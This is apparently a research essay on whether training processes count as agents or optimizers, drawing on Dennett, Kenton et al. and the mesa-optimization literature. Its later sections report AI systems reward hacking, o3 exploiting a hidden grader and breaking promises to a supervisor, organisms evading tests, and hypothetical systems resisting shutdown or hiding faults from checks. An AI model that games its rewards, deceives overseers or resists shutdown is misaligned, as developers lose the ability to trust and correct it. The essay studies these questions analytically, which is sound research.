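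Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. The definition is meant to exclude a bottle cap, which keeps water in but won't bring back water that is already outside, and a satellite, which doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. It is also meant to exclude billiard balls bouncing around a table, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

A billiard table seems to be an optimizing system if we take "all balls at rest" as the target. The balls will come to rest somewhere however much we disturb them, and the states in which they are all at rest are a tiny fraction of the states they could be in. We can't exclude the table by forbidding targets that cover many different outcomes, because we need such a target to count training as an optimizing system. If somebody disturbs the parameters of a large model in the middle of a run, the run may end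 with quite different parameters and about the same loss, so the target has to be something like "any parameters with a low loss".

Flint's definition includes the ball because it covers optimizing systems, which are a larger class than goal-directed agents. A tree, for example, grows towards its full size and recovers if somebody cuts off a branch, but Flint doesn't count it as a goal-directed agent. A training run that converges is also an optimizing system by this definition, but that doesn't establish whether it has a goal.

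Flint thinks that optimizing systems come in degrees. A barrier across the valley stops the ball, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Training is more robust than the ball in some ways and less robust in others. If a developer freezes half of a model's parameters, gradient descent can often lower the loss by changing the rest, but if somebody deletes the data, the update rule does nothing to recover them.

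### Can a small change give it a different goal?

Flint also asks whether a microscopic change to a system could give it a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few bits in the memory of a robot that moves a vase could make it take the vase somewhere else. No such change would generally make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. This test separates training from the ball. Changing a 2 to a 3 in the formula for the slope makes the square-root program find the square root of 3. If developers swap the labels 0 and 1, the model that tells cats from dogs learns to give the opposite answers.

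But it's easy to build a ball that passes. Suppose a steel ball sits on a smooth table with an electromagnet at each end and a switch that selects which magnet is on. The ball rolls to the left-hand magnet from anywhere on the table, and flicking the switch sends it to the right-hand one. This ball doesn't seem to be pursuing anything any more than the ball in the valley does. A determined mountaineer might be much harder to redirect than the ball or the program, even though the mountaineer most clearly has a goal.

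So the test seems to measure how easily people can use a system for their own purposes. That flexibility is an important feature of gradient descent, since it lets developers use the same update rule for pictures of cats and for chatbots. Kenton and colleagues add that changing almost any part of a system affects where it ends up, so it isn't clear how we could identify which part is the agent by redirecting the system.

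### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, partly to exclude things that do well by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plumber could, so we can't exclude it by looking only at what it does.

To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues add some numbers to the example of the mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the ground, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

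0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. The next table shows how the better choice depends on the ice and the cheese.

| Mouse ends up where it chose to go | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | Right |

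The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese can differ from one attempt to the next. Kenton and colleagues give each of these a "mechanism variable", which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism variable is the mouse's rule for choosing in the case of the choice, the chance of slipping in the case of the position, and where the cheese usually is in the case of getting the cheese. Carrying the mouse to the left-hand square once changes its position but teaches it nothing about the ice. If the ice is made more or less slippery for many attempts, the position's mechanism variable changes, and the mouse can learn from that. The mouse is an agent because its rule for choosing responds to changes in the other two mechanisms.

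The method also separates ends from means by cutting connections. If the mouse's chance of getting the cheese is the same wherever it stands, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. But the mouse does respond to changes in where the cheese usually is, even though nothing else in the example depends on getting the cheese, so getting the cheese counts as an end. Finally, if the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, it should stop responding to the cheese too. This check excludes things that respond to a change for reasons unrelated to the effects of their actions.

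Kenton and colleagues don't discuss a rolling ball, but it seems to pass their test. We can treat the place where the ball comes to rest as its choice and its final height as the outcome. If we reshape the valley so that the lowest point is on the left instead of the right, the ball comes to rest on the left. If we level the ground, so that the height no longer depends on the place, the ball stays where we put it, whether the ground is high or low. The ball therefore responds to the shape of the valley only when its position affects its height, just as the mouse responds to the cheese only when its choice has some effect.

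They do prove that their method identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions, but one of these is that only an agent's decisions respond to the world in this way. If the ball isn't an agent, it violates that assumption and the theorem doesn't apply, so the theorem can't tell us whether the ball is an agent.

Someone could reply that reshaping the ground directly changes the force on the ball, whereas an agent acts because it expects a certain outcome. Kenton and colleagues describe agents this way when they explain the idea behind their definition. The distinction seems right, but it adds a requirement about how the adaptation happens, and the formal method doesn't test for it.

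In training, we can change the effects of a model's actions without changing the loss formula. On the website that promotes cooking videos, each unit of promotion raised viewers' interest by 0.25, and retraining settled at a promotion level of 1.33. If each unit instead lowered interest by 0.25, retraining would settle at 0.8. Retraining adapts when the effects change, so it is an agent by the informal definition. But the theorem also assumes that agents always make the best choice available, and retraining doesn't if the aim is a low realized loss. The levels with the lowest realized loss are 2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, and retraining settles at neither.

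### Which part of the training process adapts?

The policy with two buttons shows why Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent and the frozen policy generally isn't. If somebody swaps the two buttons' rewards during training, the policy gradually starts pressing the other button more often. It doesn't adapt if the learning rate is zero, or if the program keeps using presses recorded before the swap. If both buttons give the same reward, the rewards don't favor a change in either direction. The program applies the same update rule before and after the swap.

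So no single part adapts by itself. In the mouse example, the policy is the rule for choosing, and training makes that rule depend on the ice and the cheese. Asking which part is really the agent may be like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, a question Flint uses as a warning.

How fast a system adapts doesn't affect whether it counts as an agent, because Kenton and colleagues measure its rule for choosing after it has finished learning. Strictly, finishing would take infinitely many attempts.

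What the process adapts to can depend on how developers collected the data. In one proposed design, a program that recommends articles is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a model from records of past clicks. If people reacted to recommendations differently, those records would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the policy that training produces. They conclude that the program could still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

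Kenton and colleagues also count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, but in that system people do all of the adapting. If nobody tells the designers that the heater cools the room, they build the same thermostat as before. Training, by contrast, moves the policy towards the button that now gives more reward even if nobody tells the developers that the rewards for the two buttons have changed.

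Training can adapt to a change only when the change affects the reward. Suppose the left button starts giving electric shocks to anyone nearby, but the reward stays the same. The policy will keep pressing it. Developers who heard about the shocks would probably change the reward, so developers and training together adapt to more changes than training does alone.

The definition also becomes much easier to satisfy if we include whoever made the thing. The rock in the pipe isn't an agent, but if a plumber chose it to fit, the plumber and the rock together would be, because the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result, and consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. That seems true of the thermostat. But the plumber would be an agent without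 the rock, so we learn very little about the rock by calling the pair an agent. For training, we learn more by changing something without telling the developers and seeing whether the process adapts.

### Does the answer depend on how we look at it?

The ball passed the test of Kenton and colleagues because we treated its resting place as a choice and its height as the outcome. They acknowledge that their method depends on such modelling decisions. If we leave the cheese out of the description of the mouse, the mouse's position will look like an end in itself. Similarly, someone who recorded the player's position in the CoinRun experiments but not the coin's could conclude that training aimed at the right-hand end of the level.

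Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the description is. In a common kind of reinforcement learning called actor-critic, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues treat the actor as following the critic's advice and the critic as trying to make its estimates accurate, so a detailed description contains two agents with different goals. The actor by itself doesn't seem to be pursuing reward, because it won't respond to a change in how actions lead to reward if the critic's estimates stay the same. A coarser description that leaves out the critic contains one agent, which does try to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. However, their method wrongly merges a person and a robot into one agent when the two share exactly the same goal.

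Abel and colleagues conclude from cases like these that we can measure agency only relative to a frame. They start from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that we have to make a choice for each of these conditions, not only for the boundary.

Whether a thing is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does something, in a sense, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. Whether a thing has a goal depends on which goals we consider meaningful. If any goal counted, a rock would qualify, because we could say its goal is to convince observers that it is a rock. Whether a thing adapts depends on which changes count. We might say that a fixed policy adapts because it acts differently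 in different situations, or that it doesn't because it always acts the same way in the same situation.

| What we draw the boundary around | What we count as adapting | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| The finished policy | It acts differently when its input changes. | Yes |
| The finished policy | It acts differently on the same input when its actions have new effects. | No |
| The training process | It produces a different policy when actions have new effects. | Yes, if the effects change the reward |
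| The update rule | The formula changes when actions have new effects. | No |
| The ball | It comes to rest elsewhere when somebody reshapes the valley. | Yes |

If they are right, "Is training an agent?" has no answer until we specify a frame, much as "Is the passenger moving?" has no answer until we specify whether we mean relative to the train or the ground. Once we choose a frame, the answer may be a definite yes or no that we can check by experiment. Changing the frame doesn't change what the policy does when somebody swaps the buttons.

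The comparison with motion is imperfect, however. A passenger sitting still on a train going 100 km/h is moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one measurement into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for converting judgments of agency between frames. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work.

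They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that people have to choose one. Doctors have to choose the temperature above which a patient has a fever, and several choices would be reasonable, but 20°C wouldn't. Some frames for agency likewise seem worse than others. A frame that includes the zero reward function would let us attribute the same goal to the ball, the training process and the rock, and nothing they did could count against it.

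Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames. They suggest that Dennett's idea that it is useful to understand certain systems as agents could become a principle for selecting the frames that help most with prediction or explanation. We can already predict where the ball will go from the slope and the thickness of the syrup, so a frame that gives it a goal seems to add little.

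## Does it help to describe training as wanting something?

Nobody can work out by hand what behavior a reward will produce over a long training run. It may be quicker to ask what someone would do if they wanted that reward and didn't mind how they got it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of predicting behavior, even for things that have no thoughts.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's composition. From the design stance, we assume it works as its makers intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to do whatever serves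 those wants.

For a training run, the physical stance would mean following the currents in thousands of chips. The design stance means calculating the next change from the update rule, which is easy with one parameter and laborious with billions. With the intentional stance, we skip the calculation and expect training to seek a low loss, but this is riskier. If a programming mistake makes the program add the slope instead of subtracting it, that expectation will be wrong, while a prediction made by tracing the currents would still be right.

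Dennett applied the intentional stance to natural selection too, which is why he wrote so often about what "Mother Nature" wanted. He held that selection is blind and mechanical, but that there are still reasons for what it produces. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest because it will then get more food, though neither the chick nor anything else needs to know this. Dennett called this kind of reason a free-floating rationale, and he used talk of Mother Nature as a short way to state such reasons. Likewise, the reason the policy in CoinRun ran right was that the coin had always been there.

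He thought a stance is justified when it captures a real pattern, one that lets us predict a thing from much less information than a full physical description would need. He imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle as a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would correctly predict the broker's finger movements but miss that many different movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way.

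Realists about belief and desire object that a useful way of speaking needn't be true. Sailors can find their position by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists. On the realist view, predictions based on desires succeed because desires help cause behavior, as when a thirsty person's desire for water helps cause the walk to the tap. If a prediction about training succeeds for some other reason, its success is not evidence that training has a desire.

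Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. No part of a chair is its centre of gravity, yet it is true that the chair tips over when that point is no longer above its base. So two people could agree about everything a training run will do and still disagree about whether it wants anything. The objection that it doesn't really want anything seems stronger for training than for people, though, because anyone can read the update rule and see why predictions based on what training "wants" come out right.

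### Agents and devices

Even on Dennett's view, we need to know how well the intentional stance predicts compared with the alternatives. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal, on the assumption that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Since both kinds of description can fit any system, they compare how probable each made the system's actual behaviour. If we start with no preference between the two,

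probability of being an agent = A ÷ (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, and D is the probability that the device descriptions gave to them. Each is an average over many possible goals or rules.

Orseau and colleagues take their informal examples from Dennett. Physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, but if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the network's mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers.

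The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. In the device descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
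| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The long route is still evidence for an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach and something that simply reacted to walls would be unlikely to reach it.

These odds apply only to the descriptions being compared. In another test, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description did better than an agent with a fixed goal, but much worse than an agent whose goal could change. The results also depend on how the method counts computation. An agent description specifies a goal, and the best actions must then be computed from it. If that computation isn't counted, while device descriptions are penalized for their computing time, nearly everything may look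 like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest a penalty for agent descriptions.

We can apply the same comparison to gradient descent. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)², w is 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. We can calculate from the update rule that the next value of w will be exactly 0.6. If we knew only that "it wants a low loss", we would expect a value nearer to 3, and 3 itself most of all. The device description is therefore clearly better for predicting a single step. For a whole run, however, calculating the exact result means carrying out the training, and a developer would like a forecast before paying for it. Talk of wanting could be most useful for making that forecast.

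### Expect a loophole that pays

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training a policy to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it, and the developers assumed a high score would mean racing well. Instead, the policy found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

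Someone who imagined a player interested only in points would have had a reason to look for targets that reappear, even without knowing how the policy learned. A similar forecast works for evolutionary programs, which may use no gradients. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs subverted their intentions or exposed bugs in their code. In one case from the 1990s, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for how fast they moved over the ground, hoping they would evolve to walk well. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over. In another, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant separately and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and not copy themselves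 during it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. One model found a hidden grading program in its workspace that checked for a particular text-handling pattern. The model added that pattern to its own code, although it had nothing to do with the task.

There seems to be a real pattern here, in Dennett's sense. The mechanisms have little in common, and a step-by-step account of one would not explain the others, but in every case it helps to look for whatever the score rewards by mistake. The evidence is one-sided, however. Researchers report the loopholes that their programs found, and Højmark and colleagues picked their examples for being striking. Hardly anyone reports a run in which a loophole was available but went unused.

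### Don't expect the best one

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) says that many current models likely finish reinforcement learning without engaging in some kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

Suppose that on a certain kind of task, honest work gets a reward of 1, a clumsy trick gets 2, and a clever trick gets 10. At the start of training, the policy uses the clumsy trick in 1% of its attempts and the clever trick in one attempt in a million. Over 100,000 attempts, it will use the clumsy trick roughly a thousand times or more, and each use makes that trick more likely. It has only about a 10% chance of using the clever trick even once, unless other updates happen to make that trick more likely. Someone who expected the clever trick because "training wants reward" would be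 wrong in about nine out of ten runs.

The rule of Orseau and colleagues shows how badly this prediction can fail. Take the policy that keeps pressing the left button 99.9% of the time after somebody swaps the two buttons' rewards. The device description gives ten more left presses a probability of 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. If an agent that wanted reward and had noticed the swap would press the right button 95% of the time, describing the policy as such an agent gives the same ten presses a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

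Penalizing a reward hack can have the same effect as the model never having found it. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model that tries a hack early in training, gets caught a few times, and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward than honest work. A person who wanted the reward might have thought of the subtler version.

Researchers who want to study reward hacking can tell the model about the hacks instead of waiting for it to find them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* does this with both prompts and specially written training documents, and tracks how often the open model Olmo-7b hacks its reward over the course of reinforcement learning. These hints change what the policy samples, but not how the update rule uses those samples.

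A more accurate forecast would be that training will find loopholes that earn reward and that the policy is likely to stumble on, unless reaching them requires a loss now for a later gain that the update doesn't credit. Describing training as wanting something gives a first rough guess, but most of this forecast comes from knowing how the policy samples and how the update assigns credit.

### Predicting motivations without giving training any

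Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to make similar forecasts without attributing desires to the training process. Like Turner's argument, their behavioural selection model starts from the computations inside an AI that training strengthens when they lead to rewarded actions, which they call "cognitive patterns". To predict which patterns training will strengthen, we work out what actions each pattern would lead to, then trace whether those actions would cause it to be strengthened.

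They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it "believes" will lead to some result. They use this definition only to predict what the model does, and don't claim that the model contains any part structured like a belief or a motive. So they take something like Dennett's intentional stance towards the trained model, but not towards training.

Suppose a programming task has ten tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. The reward is the number of tests passed. The program also copies that number to a log file, which the update rule never reads.

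| What the pattern favours | What it does | Number in the log | Reward in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Writes a correct program | 9 | 9 |
| Passing the tests | Also gives the wrong answer that the faulty test expects | 10 | 10 |
| A high number in the log, when it can edit the log | Ignores the task and writes 100 in the log | 100 | 0 |
| A high number in the log, when it can't edit the log | Passes all the tests | 10 | 10 |

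The last two rows have the same motivation, but training strengthens it only when the model can't edit the log. Anyone who says training wants a high score has to specify which score they mean. In the behavioural selection model, we find out by checking which score changes the parameters.

In the table, the pattern that produces correct code scores 9 and a less honest one scores 10, so the less honest one may prevail even if the developers wanted correct code. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a pattern can do well by favouring something that goes along with being strengthened, as passing the tests does here, even if it doesn't favour reward itself.

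This approach doesn't give a single answer either. Mallen and Shlegeris find several kinds of motivation that would all do as well as possible in a simple case, including wanting reward, wanting some distant result for which gaining influence is useful, and a mixture of narrow habits that together earn full reward. Choosing between them requires knowing which patterns the model is likely to have already, for instance from its earlier training on text. They compare this to Bayesian inference, which combines starting probabilities with new evidence. They expect their approach to help little if every update depends heavily on the model's existing habits. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the approach's most important omission is a model's own reflection, which could change its motivations.

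The Price equation and Apollo Research's trait-selection framework serve a similar purpose, using measured quantities rather than desires. They take more work than asking what something that loves reward would do, but they can also explain why exploiting a loophole might never become common, even if it earns reward.

### Models that treat their grader as wanting something

A trained model can also take the intentional stance toward its grader. It may have learned from its training data what a grader is, and may then choose the actions it thinks the grader would prefer. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It doesn't show in the model's behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

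To make it visible, the researchers gave models false beliefs about graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks in which graders rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users preferred the longer for-loops. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then measured how much more often the first copy used list comprehensions than the second.

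They needed both copies because documents about list comprehensions might make any model use more of them. If both copies use them 60% of the time, the difference is zero. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Some models did reason that they should side with the user because a grader would reward that.

Later versions of o3 shifted towards the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, but the strength of the shift varied between sets. The average difference changed comparatively little when the documents involved a conflict between two other parties, such as users and a fictional EU regulation.

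The clearest numbers come from a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish its task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
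|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that had learned that graders reward honesty. That copy's good behaviour apparently depended on what it had learned about who was rewarding it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes how they checked the measure. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the largest difference always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the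 ordinary version. A reward-hacking version of the model Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which fitted Redwood's view that it had picked up hacking less strongly.

The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results may not apply to released models. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* expected safety training to make models favor the leadership's preferences, and also thought it was odd to ask a model to believe that a company had a strong policy on for-loops. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

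The effect did not appear in vigji's December 2026 experiment, which compared Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3. But it is evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always make a model care more about its grader.

Even the strongest of these results concerns how models act on their beliefs about graders. The beliefs were false, and the two copies of each model held opposite ones. If both copies do what they believe the grader wants, their behaviour can tell us a good deal about the models, but it can't show what the training process wants, or whether it wants anything.

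The rise between the early and late versions of o3 is evidence about training if reinforcement learning caused it. But the update rule would strengthen guessing what a grader rewards in the same way as any other habit that earns reward.

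## What does the mesa-optimization literature mean by a base optimizer?

Researchers who study whether a trained model might pursue goals of its own often call the process that trained it a "base optimizer". The term comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it is one level below the training algorithm that found it. They call the training algorithm's objective the "base objective", which can sound like a goal that the algorithm has, so their definitions matter.

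### The bottle cap and the liver

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, however well it keeps water in, because only its designer did any searching. They therefore say that a system has a purpose if something optimized it for a job, but has a goal only if it optimizes something itself. Every trained model has a purpose, but a model that recognises cats generally has no goal in this sense.

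The bottle cap example first appeared in Filan's essay *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was looking for counterexamples to the idea that a system optimizes any quantity that would be much lower without it. Without a working liver, Filan would earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would leave Filan with more money. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing Filan's bank balance. Filan concluded that a good definition of optimization should refer to how a system works inside.

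### Base and mesa-objectives

The base objective is whatever criterion the base optimizer uses to choose between possible models, such as a low loss. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose between its own possible outputs. Programmers specify the first but not the second. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

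Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π for a policy, E for an average, and "argmax" for the choice that makes a quantity largest. The mesa-objective O_mesa appears only in the second formula, so training scores the policy's behavior, not its objective. Suppose one cleaning robot aims for clean floors and another for a full dust bag. They get the same score as long as the easiest dust to collect is on the floor. Later, the second robot may find a potted plant and vacuum up the soil to fill its bag.

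The paper illustrates the two objectives with evolution, whose base objective is roughly genetic fitness, and people, who care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A footnote calls this an "evocative analogy" that the authors don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. The analogy clearly fails in one respect, because natural selection can steadily lower a population's average fitness, as it did among the cooperators and defectors.

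Hubinger and colleagues generally think of the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm, "not as an intelligent agent choosing to create a subagent". They reject "optimization daemons", an earlier term for optimizers that arise inside other optimizers, as potentially misleading because it grew out of discussions of humans and evolution and "carries anthropomorphic connotations".

### Does gradient descent fit the definition?

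Hubinger and colleagues count a learning algorithm as an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters and improves them with respect to some objective. Gradient descent fits this description only loosely.

With the loss (w − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.6 without evaluating any alternatives or checking afterwards whether 0.6 is better. Some programs add a line search, which is a search in the ordinary sense because it tries several step lengths and keeps the best. From w = 0, learning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1 would give losses of 5.76, 0 and 12.96, so the program would use 0.5. A program could also set the slope, 2(w − 3), to zero and solve for w = 3 directly. A commenter on Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay written in reply to the paper, regards a program like this as an optimizer too, although it never moves from one candidate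 to another.

Plain gradient descent visits one candidate after another, each usually better than the last. Filan counts gradient ascent, the same method used to raise a number, as optimization for this reason. But the ball creeping through syrup also gets a little lower at every moment, so only the definition's other requirement, that the objective be explicitly represented, can exclude the ball.

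Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, so in the one-parameter example a programmer could delete the loss and write 2(w − 3) in its place without changing any step. The paper says that the base objective in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return, meaning the expected total reward, but REINFORCE neither stores nor estimates that quantity, so on a strict reading it isn't an optimizer. When developers discount later rewards in the usual way, the update may not be the slope of any function, so it is unclear what the base objective would be.

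An interview with Hubinger on the podcast AXRP suggests a looser reading. Filan asked him about a bad programmer who writes a program for getting through mazes. The program has a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path, and another called "my_maximizer", which actually minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the path length, whatever its variables are called. By the same reasoning, if a mistake makes a training program add the slope instead of subtracting it, the base objective is a high loss.

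Under this reading, gradient descent counts as an optimizer, but the physicist's simulation of a rolling ball does too. "Optimizer" in this sense therefore describes only a kind of calculation.

### Selection and control

Demski thinks the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of things that people should keep apart, selection and control. In selection, a process can try any of the available options and find out how good each one is, and only its final answer matters. A typical case is a program that tests one set of parameters after another and outputs the best. In control, there is only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can't try a flight path and then undo it, and each turn affects which turns it can make next.

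Demski's "selection" is broader than the selection involved in sorting stones or breeding dogs. It requires options that a process could try, but not a population or copying.

The paper's definition covers only selection, and Demski uses examples to show what it leaves out. A bottle cap has no sensors and makes no corrections. A thermostat corrects the temperature, and a plant is like a very complex thermostat with no target stored anywhere. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is and calculate its steering from a formula. Because it doesn't search, it has no goal under the paper's definition, even if it represents its target explicitly. A chess program involves both selection and control, since it searches through many moves to choose each one and every move counts in the real game. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program in this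 series.

One of the paper's authors replied that the focus on selection came from an intuition about unfamiliar situations. Given a very different input, a system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The author had fairly low confidence in this argument. They also said that a definition based only on behaviour would be better, because the harm comes from behaviour, but that they and their co-authors hadn't been able to find one.

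Demski puts gradient descent "solidly" on the selection side. Its feedback is imperfect because it uses random batches, and it moves only to nearby parameters, but Demski doesn't think either fact changes this. Developers are happy to run gradient descent for millions of steps before it produces anything useful. They would hesitate to run it on a live website, though, because performance can get much worse before it improves. Demski's criteria classify the website that promotes cooking videos differently from ordinary training.

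| Feature of selection | Training on a fixed set of pictures | Retraining a website's model on its own viewers |
|---|---|---|
| The process could test any option at any time. | Yes, though it moves only to nearby ones. | No. Only the model in use gets viewers' reactions. |
| Earlier choices don't affect how good later options are. | Yes | No. Promoting the videos made viewers more interested in them. |
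| Only the final result matters. | Yes | No. Viewers are affected by every version. |

Retraining the website's model is therefore a control problem, but the update rule treats it as a selection problem, so retraining settled at a promotion level of 1.33 when 2 would have been better.

Natural selection doesn't fit the criteria well either, as a commenter pointed out. How well an organism does depends on how earlier selection changed its surroundings, and no generation is the final result. Demski still considers it obviously a selection process, but admits to being somewhat confused about the distinction.

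### From "optimizer" to "agent"

Skalse, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Hubinger, describes a related confusion in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). A system can be an optimizer because it solves a mathematical problem, as gradient descent does, or because it pushes its environment in a certain direction, as people do. A computer that quickly solves large systems of equations and inequalities is an optimizer in the first sense. One that also tries to stop people from turning it off is an optimizer in the second sense, and it may be worse at solving the problems.

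Skalse thinks some arguments confuse the two senses. In *Superintelligence*, for example, Nick Bostrom describes software that gets better at managing its own search, until it plans to acquire more computers and eliminate anyone who might interrupt it. Skalse says this doesn't explain how searching well leads to acting on the world. A commenter replied that a program looking for whichever other program will produce an answer fastest might run one that hacks a bank account and buys better hardware. But the commenter agreed that this wouldn't happen if the software estimated speed with a fixed formula. Ordinary gradient descent is limited in a similar way, because it only changes a model's parameters.

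Hubinger and colleagues slide a little too, despite their warning. One of their arguments concerns why varied environments might favour mesa-optimizers. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N versions, each of which needs a different policy. Giving the policy the ability to do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x), and the remaining bits are divided among the versions. Each version then benefits from

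(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two versions, the best choice is x = 1, which uses 1 of the 100 bits. With ten versions, it is x = 5, which uses 25 bits, and with twenty, it is x = 10, which uses all 100.

Gradient descent doesn't divide up a budget, but the paper assumes that the base optimizer will choose the best x as a manager dividing one up would. Without this assumption, the argument is that in varied environments, policies that search can score higher for the same amount of training. Whether training reaches such a policy is a separate question, which the paper discusses as "reachability". It notes that a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before the procedure improves the score at all.

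Other phrases in the paper can be restated in the same way.

| Phrase in the paper | Restated without giving training a goal |
|---|---|
| The base optimizer is "incentivized to look for" a compressed policy. | Training is more likely to produce simple policies. |
| The mesa-optimizer faces a "threat of modification". | If the model scores badly, the update rule will change its parameters, and the model may predict this. |
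| The base optimizer may have to be "better at searching for problems than the mesa-optimizer is at hiding them". | Checks added to training may have to catch faults that a model disguises. |
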